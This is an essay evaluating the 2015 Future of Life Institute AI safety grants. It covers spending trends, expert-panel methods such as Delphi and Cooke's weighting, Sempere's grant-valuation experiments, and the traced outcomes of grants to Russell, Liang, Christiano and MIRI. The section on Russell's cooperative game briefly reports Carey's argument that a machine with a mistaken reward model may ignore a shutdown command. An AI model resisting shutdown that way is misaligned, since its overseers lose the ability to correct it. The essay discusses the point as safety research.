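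The counterfactual figure is the right one for a funder deciding whether to give. By May 2015 Musk had already committed his money, so Open Philanthropy only needed to know what its own would add. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, when several funders report on the same projects and a reader wants to add up their claims. Neither method accounts for projects that would have received money from outside the competition, so an evaluator has to subtract those first.

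### Spending on AI safety from 2014 to 2016

The remaining source of evidence is the size of the whole field. In a survey of safety budgets that AI Impacts published in 2017, Sebastian Farquhar estimated that spending almost doubled each year.

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
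| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

Farquhar credited FLI's grants with triggering the growth in smaller technical projects in 2016. The simplest way to estimate the grants' effect is to subtract them from that year's spending. If grantees spent 37% of their $6.7 million in 2016, as Farquhar assumed, the grants accounted for about $2.5 million. Without that money, spending would have been about $4.1 million, a rise of 24% instead of 100%.

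But spending had already grown by 87% in 2015, a year in which Farquhar assumed the grantees had spent nothing. At that rate, it would have reached $6.1 million in 2016 without the grants, leaving $0.4 million to attribute to them. If it had instead grown by the same dollar amount as in 2015, it would have reached $4.8 million, leaving about $1.7 million. The estimated effect of the round thus ranges from $0.4 million to $2.5 million, depending on the assumed trend, and three annual figures are too few to show which assumption is right.

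The estimates are also partly circular. Farquhar calculated academic spending by spreading FLI's grants over several years, not by asking the universities what they had spent, so the growth in academic spending is largely the grants themselves. Evidence of a wider effect would have to come from spending that FLI didn't fund.

The figures are rough in other ways. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows a rise of 61%. He was also not entirely independent of the round, since the version published by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) acknowledges FLI's funding of the research project behind it. There's no sign that this affected his numbers, and he listed their weaknesses at length.

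### Other explanations for the growth

Farquhar dated the field's rapid growth from the publication of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book's timing fits better than that of the grants because it can also account for the growth in 2015, nearly all of which came from MIRI and from companies. The book may have influenced donors as well as researchers. If so, Musk's gift and the field's growth would share a cause, and some of the growth that followed the gift would have happened without it. But timing alone can't separate the book's effect from those of the Puerto Rico conference, the open letter or the publicity around Musk's pledge, which all came within months of one another. The pledge could even have helped before anyone spent the money, by making other donors take the field seriously.

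Progress in deep learning should have affected companies most, because they were building the systems and could afford to hire. Their spending on safety rose by $0.9 million in 2016, a little over a quarter of the total increase. The grants probably did not cause this part of the growth, since they mostly paid for university research on other subjects.

The company spending figures make the number of people involved look larger than it was. Farquhar assumed that each researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, so a $0.9 million increase represents only three people. Most of DeepMind's new safety staff arrived at the very end of 2016. Several important researchers had moved to DeepMind or OpenAI from nonprofits and universities. According to AI Impacts, a lightly funded researcher who moved to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much as before, so measured spending could jump without anyone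 joining the field.

Public agencies also began to take an interest, but the open letter is a plausible alternative to the grants as an explanation. Open Philanthropy reported that Stuart Russell had persuaded the National Science Foundation (NSF) to include language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals. An NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the grants had contributed. It also thought that a US military programme on explainable AI might be related to interest in the grant round, but had no specific evidence.

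Finally, some of the grants may have replaced other money. A professor with an FLI grant might not apply to the National Science Foundation, and a donor who sees that an institute has a new grant might give to another cause. If half of the $2.5 million replaced money that safety researchers would have received anyway, spending in 2016 would have been about $5.3 million without the round, a rise of 62%. The other funders can still put that money to good use, but it adds to AI safety only if it stays in the field.

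Subtracting work that would have happened anyway also makes the people test's threshold of 67 researcher-years harder to reach. If 30% of the funded work would have happened without the grants, the round's $6.7 million directly added at most 47 researcher-years. The other 20 would have to come from people who kept working on AI safety after their grants ended.

The case for the grants is strongest in university research. Farquhar found no academic technical work on AI safety before 2016, and when it began, most of the money for it came through FLI. His narrow definition exaggerates the change, but neither Bostrom's book nor the companies' hiring would explain why so many small university projects began in the same year. Farquhar warned that this funding would largely run out in 2018, so a natural test is whether the researchers and their students stayed with the subject once they had to find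 other money.

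## Asking experts to value grants

FLI has not released the records an evaluator would need to compare winners with losers, and 75 finalists would probably be too few anyway. An evaluator can still ask experts in the field, who can weigh things that can't be counted, such as whether a result surprised anyone or whether a professor would have changed direction without the money. But hardly anyone can check the experts' answers afterwards, so a lot depends on how the evaluator sets up the panel.

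### Choices in designing a panel

The people who know most about a grant are usually those who received it, awarded it or worked with the recipients. They also have something at stake, but leaving them out loses information. Picking the most eminent outsiders doesn't solve the problem. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who designed one of the main methods for scoring experts, wrote in Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

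The question "How valuable was this grant?" is too vague. One expert may rate the quality of the research, another the difference the money made, and another the benefit per dollar. Experts also need to know whether to judge a grant by what was known when it was made or by how it turned out.

The answer format limits what experts can express. On a scale from one to five, the best grant can score only five times as much as the worst, which is too small a range if a few grants produce most of a portfolio's value. Ratios ("grant A is 50 times as valuable as grant B") allow for larger differences, but they stop making sense when one of the grants did harm. Dividing 100 points among the grants allows negative numbers, though people find it hard to judge dozens of grants at once.

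Discussion lets panellists share facts that only one of them knows. It also lets a confident or senior person sway the rest, so the evaluator should collect each panellist's answers before the discussion starts.

How an evaluator combines experts' answers can matter more than the answers themselves. Suppose three experts say that a grant was worth 1, 10 and 1,000 times as much as some reference grant. The median is 10, the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 22, and the ordinary average is 337, because one extreme answer can outweigh all the others in an average. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in experts' single-number forecasts are so uneven that an average may never stabilize, however many people the evaluator asks.

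### The Delphi method and Cooke's method

In the *Delphi method*, experts answer separately and anonymously, usually giving reasons. The organiser sends everyone a summary, and the experts can then revise their answers. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior panellist to disagree with a famous one. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of a childbirth injury, groups Delphi with committees as methods that force experts to agree. An organiser can avoid much of this problem by publishing the spread of final answers as well as the median.

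*Cooke's method* gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Each expert first answers questions whose answers the organiser knows but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a low figure that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below the low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high figure.

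The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If the true answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 times in one expert's four intervals, that expert's score is about 0.62. If they fall five times in each of another expert's intervals, that expert was badly overconfident and scores about 0.00014. The organiser multiplies the calibration score by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. With equally narrow ranges, the first expert would count more than 4,000 times as much as the second.

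Such lopsided weights occur in practice. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 questions with known answers, and two received 93% of the weight. Both were surgical residents, who are still in training. They expected fewer deaths than the rest of the group, so the weighting lowered the final estimates considerably.

There is reasonable evidence that the method helps. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, studied 530 experts and 580 questions with known answers. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved the forecasts by 46% over combining only their best guesses. Weighting the experts by their performance raised the improvement to 65%. So an evaluator who can't score the experts can still get most of the benefit by asking for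 ranges.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out a weakness in some of the earlier evidence for Cooke's weights. These weights had scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but the comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights.

The method usually requires eight to 15 questions with known answers, according to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study. Such questions are scarce for AI safety grants because nobody knows the counterfactual value of even one grant. An evaluator could ask experts about facts that can be looked up, such as how many citations a paper had by 2020. But an expert who guesses citation counts well may have no idea what a professor would have done without a grant.

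An expert's errors on questions about the same subject also tend to be related. If all 20 questions concern citations of the round's papers, an expert who misjudges how fast citations grew across machine learning will miss most of them in the same direction because of that one mistake. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimated that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

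FLI could supply better questions from its own files. It could find out how many of the roughly 38 losing finalists carried out the same project with other money, and ask panellists to estimate the number. This question is close to what the panel needs to judge. The answers can come after the interviews, since *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* allows for ones that arrive later in the study.

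### Six researchers and nine grants

Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute first tried asking people to value pieces of research rather than grants. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six people from the effective altruism community each spent an hour or two comparing 15 works, from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other.

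The participants mostly agreed on how to rank the works but not on how much more valuable one was than another. One participant rated the most valuable work about 100,000 times as valuable as the least valuable, while another put the ratio in the trillions. Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step answers implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times.

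In 2022, Sempere applied a longer procedure to nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI (*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*).

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | AI safety research | $1,145,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2018 class | $1,135,000 |
| Ought | General support | $525,000 |
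| University of Oxford | Research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 |
| Wilson Center | Seminars on AI policy | $400,000 |
| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Scholarships | about $159,000 |
| MIRI | Retraining programme for AI safety | $150,000 |
| AI Impacts | General support | $100,000 |
| Stanford University | Machine learning security | $100,000 |

The scholarship figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* puts the fellowship at $1,245,000, which is $110,000 more than in Sempere's list. The nine grants cost about $4.1 million by Sempere's figures.

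The six participants were friends or colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted: Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen, Jaime Sevilla, Daniel Filan and one who stayed anonymous. Sempere asked them to estimate the grants' relative counterfactual value in hindsight. He chose counterfactual value over the Shapley value because it is easier to estimate.

Each participant valued the grants in several ways:

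1. They compared pairs of grants in the app, this time giving a range such as "1 to 10 times as valuable", which they were 90% sure contained the right answer.
2. They filled in a tree of estimates. They compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. One participant guessed that such a year reduced *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, by 0.03%.
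3. They looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess for each grant, which Sempere scaled so that each person's guesses added up to 100.
4. They discussed the grants for an hour, about a month later, and then divided roughly 100 points among them.

Not everyone completed every step. One participant used only the app before the discussion, and another read the notes instead of attending.

The first two steps should have given similar answers, but they often didn't. Five people used both methods on nine grants, which makes 45 pairs of ranges, and in 19 of these the two ranges didn't overlap. One participant's ranges didn't overlap for six of the nine grants. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the right answer, this should have happened in at most about nine pairs. At least one range in each of the 19 pairs must have missed the right answer. Sempere's calculations may have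 caused part of the problem, because they used geometric means and were far off when some answers were negative.

After the discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, which supported the AI governance group GovAI, one participant's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 points. Another's ran from −16 to 54, because that participant thought the grant might have done harm. The other four ranges began between 20 and 48 points and ended between 90 and 233. All six included 48 to 54 points, but ranges this wide overlap easily, and the widest would overlap with almost any positive estimate.

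Many participants gave most of the value to one grant. Before the discussion, one participant assigned 71% to the Oxford grant and 21% to the scholarships, leaving 8% for the other seven grants. Participants widely considered several grants nearly worthless, and they disagreed about how harmful a grant could be. If the Oxford grant produced half the value, it was nearly nine times as valuable per dollar as the others combined. These estimates fit the theory of heavy-tailed returns, although people who already believe the theory may assign their points to match it.

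### How much agreement is worth

Sempere regarded the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy. The participants may have agreed because they had learned the same facts, or because of social pressure. Deferring to one person can be reasonable if that person knows the most about the grant. But the participants knew each other and used their real names in the discussion, so there is no way to tell good reasons for deferring from bad ones.

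The participants had also all read the same briefing, in which Sempere summarised the grants and included some opinions. Some participants complained about the opinions, while others found them useful. Sempere argued that anchoring on the briefing might not matter if the result was accurate, but this is circular because nobody could independently check whether the briefing was right. Sempere said that a repeat should start with facts and sources, and show any opinions only after people had made their own estimates.

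Shared social networks are harder to correct for. At least four of the six had taken part in the earlier test, and people who share friends and reading tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined estimate is only as accurate as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent people. For six people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7 people. Even a thousand people with that correlation would be no more accurate than two independent ones. Recruiting a few panellists from elsewhere would therefore help far more than adding more from the same community.

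Sempere suggested a better test, in which a separate group values the same grants without seeing the first group's answers. If both groups valued the Oxford grant far above the others, social pressure within one meeting couldn't explain the agreement.

The experiment took only 20 to 40 hours in total, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. For important decisions, Sempere recommended slower methods in which evaluators state how a grant is supposed to make a difference.

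### A chain of probabilities for one grant

Sempere gave an example of a slower method for GovAI. It starts with the chance that someone builds *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, before 2030. Each later step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Single figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% |
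| Its developers build it in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| The developer is DeepMind | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| GovAI makes a good outcome more likely | 5 points (from 50% to 55%) | 0.1 to 10 points |

Sempere's main reason for the five points was that Allan Dafoe of GovAI had become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance.

Multiplying the single figures gives 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, so GovAI would reduce existential risk by about 0.16 percentage points. Sempere reports half of that, 0.081. The calculation probably also multiplied by the initial 50% chance of a good outcome, which it shouldn't have, because the five percentage points already measure the change from that starting level.

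Sempere reports 0.52 points, but the printed ranges give an average of only about 0.05. The median is lower still, at about 0.01 points, because a small chance of a very large effect pulls up the average. The post later uses 0.72 for what seems to be the same estimate as the 0.52, so the figures may come from different drafts.

Sempere cites another researcher's estimate that reducing existential risk by 0.01 points is worth $100 million to $1 billion. Using that estimate, each version of the calculation implies a different value for GovAI.

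| Calculation | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Implied value |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges, as reported | 0.52 | $5 billion to $52 billion |
| Single figures, multiplied correctly | 0.16 | $1.6 billion to $16 billion |
| Single figures, as reported | 0.081 | $0.8 billion to $8 billion |
| Ranges, average when recalculated | 0.05 | $0.5 billion to $5 billion |
| Ranges, median when recalculated | 0.01 | $0.1 billion to $1 billion |

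The highest estimate is about 50 times the lowest, although all five describe the same organisation and come from one person's inputs. Some of that spread comes from arithmetic errors, which anyone can fix, and the rest from real uncertainty. If the ranges are right, there is a 90% chance that the true effect is between about 0.0006 and 0.2 points, a nearly 400-fold range. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether GovAI did more good than another organisation with a similar chain.

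The chain values everything that GovAI does, not what this grant added. So it doesn't show that the $429,770 grant was a bargain, even though the lowest value in the table is over 200 times the size of the grant. And at these prices, the grant would be worth its cost if it reduced existential risk by one part in 2.3 million. Nobody can distinguish an effect that small from no effect, or even from slight harm. Almost any project with a plausible story would pass this test, so we learn little about a project when it passes.

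The chain also covers only one route to impact. GovAI may have done more good by training people who went to work elsewhere, and the calculation doesn't include that benefit.

Its advantage is that readers can check it. Someone who disagrees with the five points can replace them with one and see the result fall to a fifth. Readers can't do this when a panellist gives a grant 71 points, because the score doesn't show the assumptions behind it.

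### Judging grants from public information

A quicker approach is for one person to look up what happened to each grant. In 2021 Sempere did this for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to individuals and new projects, often in AI safety. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* covers the November 2018 and April 2019 funding rounds. Sempere rated each grant after a brief search of Google and two online forums.

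| Result | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven grants met or exceeded expectations, six fell short, and six left too little information to judge. Leaving out the last group gives a success rate of 65% (11 of 17), but this assumes that those grants did as well as the others, and failed projects may leave fewer traces. Counting all six as failures could be just as wrong, because Sempere followed up on some grants and learned that their recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

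The success rate is best reported as a range, from 48% (11 of 23) if all six missing grants failed to 74% (17 of 23) if all six succeeded. These bounds require no assumption about the missing grants, and the gap between them shows how much the evaluator doesn't know. Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, and counting them as unknown widens the gap.

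| Grants counted | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 23, by number | 48% | 74% |
| 23, by dollars | 41% | 76% |
| All 28, by number | 39% | 79% |
| All 28, by dollars | 33% | 81% |

The bounds are wider when grants are weighted by dollars because the grants with little information were larger than average. The easiest way to narrow the bounds is to write to the recipients. Each reply from one of the six would narrow the gap by about four percentage points.

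The bounds allow for missing information but not for mistaken ratings. Only one person rated the grants, and success depended on expectations that the fund hadn't always made clear. In the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement *April 2019* (2019), fund manager Oliver Habryka explained a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student. Habryka admired how Turner worked but thought it very unlikely that his topic, measuring an AI system's impact on its surroundings, would lead to much progress on the core problems. If Turner had then written several good papers on that topic, one evaluator could call the grant a success and another could say that it had led to little progress on the core problems, as Habryka expected.

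The ratings also don't measure what the money added. Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as more successful than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. But Miles had other income, and Sempere didn't know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor.

If an evaluator of the 2015 round found nothing about ten of the 37 projects, the upper and lower bounds on the success rate would be 27 percentage points apart. But the knowledge test requires only two successful grants, so once the evaluator has found two that clearly qualify, the missing projects can't change its result.

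### More recent surveys

Nobody appears to have published a panel's valuation of the 2015 grants. The closest recent work is a survey on which kinds of research deserve money next. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, but only 53 took part. For each area they knew, participants rated its importance and how much progress another $10 million could bring within two years, both on a scale of one to five. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings.

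So few people rated each area that the ranking is fragile. Research on how new abilities emerge as AI models grow ranked first, with 21.25 out of 25. Its perfect average for importance came from three people. If one of them had answered four instead of five, the area would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because they had too few ratings, and described the results as directional.

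The respondents also chose which areas to rate, mostly ones they had expertise in. This put the questions to people who understood them, but it may have favoured popular subjects and the respondents' own work. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and ready for investment. A panel on the 2015 round should assign its members grants to rate instead of letting them choose.

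*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how 50 blog readers with experience of AI safety or of funding it valued different achievements. They compared each achievement with one additional technical safety researcher graduating from a training programme. The median respondent thought that giving $125,000 to a good grantmaker was worth as much as one such graduate, although answers varied widely. At that rate, the 2015 round's $6.7 million would have had to add about 54 researchers to the field to be worth its cost. The people test is much easier to pass because it requires only 67 researcher-years, which 54 researchers would complete in about 15 months.

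Readers of the survey quickly found answers that looked strange together. One complained that respondents had valued a substantial improvement in US AI policy at only about $8 million. A panel should make comparisons like this to find contradictions before it settles on its final answers.

### A panel for the 2015 round

A panel of twenty people would be large enough to be useful if each judged nine grants, giving almost five opinions on every project. This would take each person two to five hours at the pace of Sempere's participants. The panel should exclude anyone who received a 2015 grant or worked for FLI or Open Philanthropy. At least half should come from outside the effective altruism community, including lawyers and economists, since more than a third of the money went to subjects other than computer science. Some members should know how universities funded computer science in 2015,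 because they can best judge whether a project would have been funded without the grant.

The evaluator should give them a short file on each grant, with its proposal summary, publications, staff and later funding, but no opinions.

The questions should cover the round's tests rather than value in general. For each grant, panellists would estimate the probability that its results met the conditions of the knowledge test. For the people test, they would give low, middle and high estimates of the researcher-years the grant added. They should be able to give negative estimates, because a grant may have kept someone from more useful safety work.

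Panellists should answer alone, read one another's anonymous reasons, and then answer again. Splitting them into two groups of ten that never communicate would show whether a consensus in one group also emerges in the other. The evaluator should publish both rounds of answers. Because there are so few good questions for scoring the experts, the main result should weight everyone equally, with Cooke's performance-based weights used only as a check.

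The evaluator must also be careful when combining the answers. Suppose the panel thinks that five grants each have a 40% chance of passing the knowledge test and that the others have no chance. No single grant is likely to pass, but if the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least two pass is 66%.

In the people test, the evaluator has to combine the full ranges of the estimates, including the unlikely successes, because adding up only the middle estimates could greatly understate the total. If each of the 37 grants had a 10% chance of adding 30 researcher-years and otherwise added none, every middle estimate would be zero, but the expected total would be 111 researcher-years, well above the threshold of 67.

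Disagreements that remain after the second round are worth publishing for each grant, along with the reasons. If two panellists value a grant differently because one thinks the student it funded would have entered the field anyway, someone can ask the student.

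## Tracing individual grants to later research, people and institutions

Asking a student what drew them into the field is one step in *process tracing*, a method political scientists use to explain single events such as the outbreak of a war. An evaluator traces a grant to what it paid for, then to the people who used that output. At each link, the evaluator asks whether something else would have been enough to produce the same result.

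Some evidence of a grant's effect is much stronger than other evidence. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% chance that a grant made a certain paper possible, then finds that the paper's acknowledgements name the funder. Researchers thank nearly everyone who pays them. If 95% of the papers that needed the grant would name the funder, and so would 70% of the team's papers that didn't need it, the acknowledgement raises the chance only to 37%. A missing acknowledgement would lower it to 7%. Much stronger evidence would be a 2016 email in which a student drops another thesis topic because the grant will pay a salary. If such an email would turn up in 20% of the cases where the grant made the paper possible and 0.5% of the others, finding it would raise the chance from 30% to 94%.

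Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. If there is a 60% chance that the grant made the paper possible, a 50% chance that the paper gave another team its method, and a 40% chance that the team would otherwise have needed two more years, there is a 12% chance that all three are true.

### Choosing which grants to trace

An evaluator who traces only the grants whose holders later became famous will probably miss failed projects. The papers in the Future of Life Institute's 2016 report name the holders of only 18 of the 37 grants. Any projects that came to nothing are probably among the other 19, although some of those grants paid for teaching or meetings and some teams had barely started. An evaluator with time for ten traces could choose five grants for their prominence and draw the other five at random.

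Seven grants illustrate most of the possible results of tracing a grant. They went to Stuart Russell, Percy Liang, Paul Christiano, MIRI, AI Impacts, the Oxford-Cambridge policy centre and the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, and totalled $2.64 million, or 39% of the listed funding. Because most of these recipients are well known, their success rate doesn't indicate how many of the other 30 grants succeeded.

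### Russell's cooperative game

Russell received $342,727 to study how machines could learn what people want. One technique for this is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone act and works out which goals would explain the behaviour. The abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* proposed "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of this technique. Russell published one in 2016 with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel.

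In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a machine play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with probabilities for what might earn the reward and updates them as it watches the person. The person may therefore earn more by demonstrating a task clearly than by doing it as fast as possible.

Uncertainty about the reward can also give the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth minus 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If the machine lets the person veto the action, and the person always judges correctly, the average rises to 6.

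The grant clearly paid for this line of work, but it can't have caused the idea, which was already in the proposal. The paper's acknowledgements also list a US military research programme, an industry-funded Berkeley centre and others, and Hadfield-Menell had a National Science Foundation fellowship. With that much other support, the paper would probably have appeared within two years even without the grant.

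Other safety researchers did use it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey of MIRI argued that the machine may ignore a shutdown command if its programmers have given it a mistaken model of the possible rewards. But MIRI also received a grant in 2015, so his paper doesn't count towards the knowledge test, which requires users outside the funded teams.

The more valuable result may be the centre that Russell opened in August 2016, fourteen months after the awards. Open Philanthropy expected it to help establish AI safety as an academic field and make the subject easier to learn, and gave it a grant 16 times as large as Russell's from the 2015 round. The centre shares its name with "Human-Compatible AI", a graduate course that Russell and two colleagues taught in spring 2016 and that the Future of Life Institute lists among the round's results.

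The sequence suggests that the 2015 grant helped lead to the centre, but other causes could account for it. Russell had co-written an article with Stephen Hawking on the dangers of advanced AI in 2014, and Open Philanthropy already admired Russell's project when it joined the round. At $100,000 a year, the centre's first grant would fund about 56 researcher-years. If the 2015 grant made the centre ten percentage points more likely, it deserves credit for 5.6 of them, more than the 3.4 it could fund directly. Russell and Open Philanthropy's staff could say when they first discussed a centre, which would be better evidence of the 2015 grant's influence than another citation count.

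### Liang, Steinhardt and unreliable predictions

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, received $255,160 for work on systems that detect when they are likely to be wrong. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) lists two papers. For the first, Liang's team built a system that considers every model consistent with its training data and answers only when they all agree. Under the paper's assumptions, every answer it gives is correct. The team tested it on a standard set of questions about US geography.

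The second paper, written with the graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, is about estimating a system's error rate without knowing the right answers. For example, suppose three classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, are equally accurate, and make their mistakes independently. If each pair agrees 82% of the time, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.82, where *p* is the chance that a classifier is right. Assuming they do better than guessing, each is right 90% of the time.

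Liang's best-known result from this period came later, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), written with Pang Wei Koh. The paper adapts *influence functions*, a method from statistics, to estimate how a model's prediction would change if one training example were missing, without retraining the model. Its acknowledgements list only two sources of funding, FLI and a Microsoft fellowship, and Liang discussed the method in an interview for FLI's series on the grants. The abstract of the grant proposal doesn't mention the method, so an evaluator who checked only whether the team had delivered what it promised would have missed this result.

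Xiaochuang Han, Byron Wallace and Yulia Tsvetkov applied influence functions to language models in 2020, and a team at Anthropic used them in 2023 on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The 2020 paper meets the deadline for the knowledge test, though Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov were trying to explain predictions and might not call themselves safety researchers. Another group could have revived the statistical technique. Even so, this is one of the stronger chains in the round, because the grant was one of only two acknowledged funding sources and people outside the original team used the result.

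Liang kept working on the subject after finding other funding. Open Philanthropy gave his group $1,337,600 for July 2017 to July 2021, to support Liang and three graduate students, and later another $1.5 million over three years. Together, the two grants were 11 times the original award. Three students working for four years is 12 researcher-years, but Open Philanthropy paid for that work, so the 2015 round deserves credit only for making Liang more likely to ask for the money and get it.

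Steinhardt's career is weaker evidence that the round advanced the field. Open Philanthropy later gave $1,111,000 over three years for his research group at Berkeley, partly to pay students. But Steinhardt was already advising Open Philanthropy on AI safety by 2015 or soon after, and Daniel Dewey, who investigated the later grant, had helped run the round.

### Christiano and predicted human judgement

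Christiano received $50,000 while at Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* describes a compromise between having a person approve every decision and leaving a machine unsupervised. The machine would act on a prediction of what the person would have done if asked. Christiano saw that the prediction might be wrong and that some tasks might be too complicated for a person to judge without help.

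Two years later, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and a second model learned to predict their choices by scoring each clip. If one clip scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 88% for a two-point lead. The system then trained to get high scores from this model, and needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

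The two are closely alike because in both, a prediction of human judgement replaces most of the judging. The later work also took up Christiano's second difficulty. Christiano's *Publications* lists a 2021 paper on summarising books with human feedback, in which a model summarises short passages and then combines the summaries, so people can check the work in small pieces.

But little evidence suggests that the grant led to any of this. The Future of Life Institute listed no paper under Christiano's name in 2016. He had been writing about machines that seek human approval since 2014, and other researchers had already trained systems on human comparisons. According to Filan (2021), Christiano went to OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team. OpenAI could provide salaries, computers and colleagues beyond what the $50,000 grant could fund.

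The grant may have given Christiano time to develop learning from human feedback or kept him from leaving the subject. He could confirm either by saying how he spent the money. Until he does, FLI can fairly claim to have spotted an exceptional researcher early, but not to have funded the method's invention.

### MIRI's mathematical agenda

MIRI's $250,000 grant paid for work on simplified models and mathematical foundations. In *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*, Kumar (2016) quotes a comparison with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out models of rockets decades before anyone reached space. FLI attributed six papers from 2016 to the grant, twice as many as to Russell's grant.

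One of them introduced *quantilizers*, which are meant to limit the damage when a machine has a slightly wrong goal. Suppose there are 1,000 plans that a person might propose, and one of them earns a very high score by exploiting a mistake in the goal. A machine that always picks the highest-scoring plan will choose that one. A quantilizer picks at random from the top 10%, so it has only a 1% chance of choosing it.

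Training on human feedback now usually includes a similar precaution, a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The engineers who introduced this penalty for language models took it from separate research on generating sequences such as melodies, so the resemblance isn't evidence of MIRI's influence.

The most admired of the six papers is about *logical induction*, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a very distant digit of π should give it a 10% chance of being a seven. The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share pays $1 if a statement is true. Prices are reasonable if no trader using a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. MIRI's team proved that an algorithm can set such prices, but it is far too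 slow to use.

A favourable review of this result persuaded Open Philanthropy to give MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, so FLI's grant of $250,000 may have helped to attract one 15 times as large. But MIRI could probably have written the paper without FLI's money. It had worked on the problem for years, and the grant was spread over three years, with each year's share equal to only about 5% of what MIRI spent in 2015.

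The mathematics of logical induction succeeded, but it hasn't yet made AI systems noticeably safer. MIRI has prioritized policy and public communication since 2024. The Future of Life Institute had expected logical induction to help a system reason about its possible successors, which could still prove useful as AI systems do more AI research. It is too early to call the work a failure, but practical benefits are taking longer than hoped.

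### AI Impacts and the survey of researchers

AI Impacts' grant of $49,310 made up 85% of the funding that Grace announced in July 2015. The proposal described two projects. One compared the brain with supercomputers by estimating how fast each passes messages through a network. The other looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, to see how likely one was in AI.

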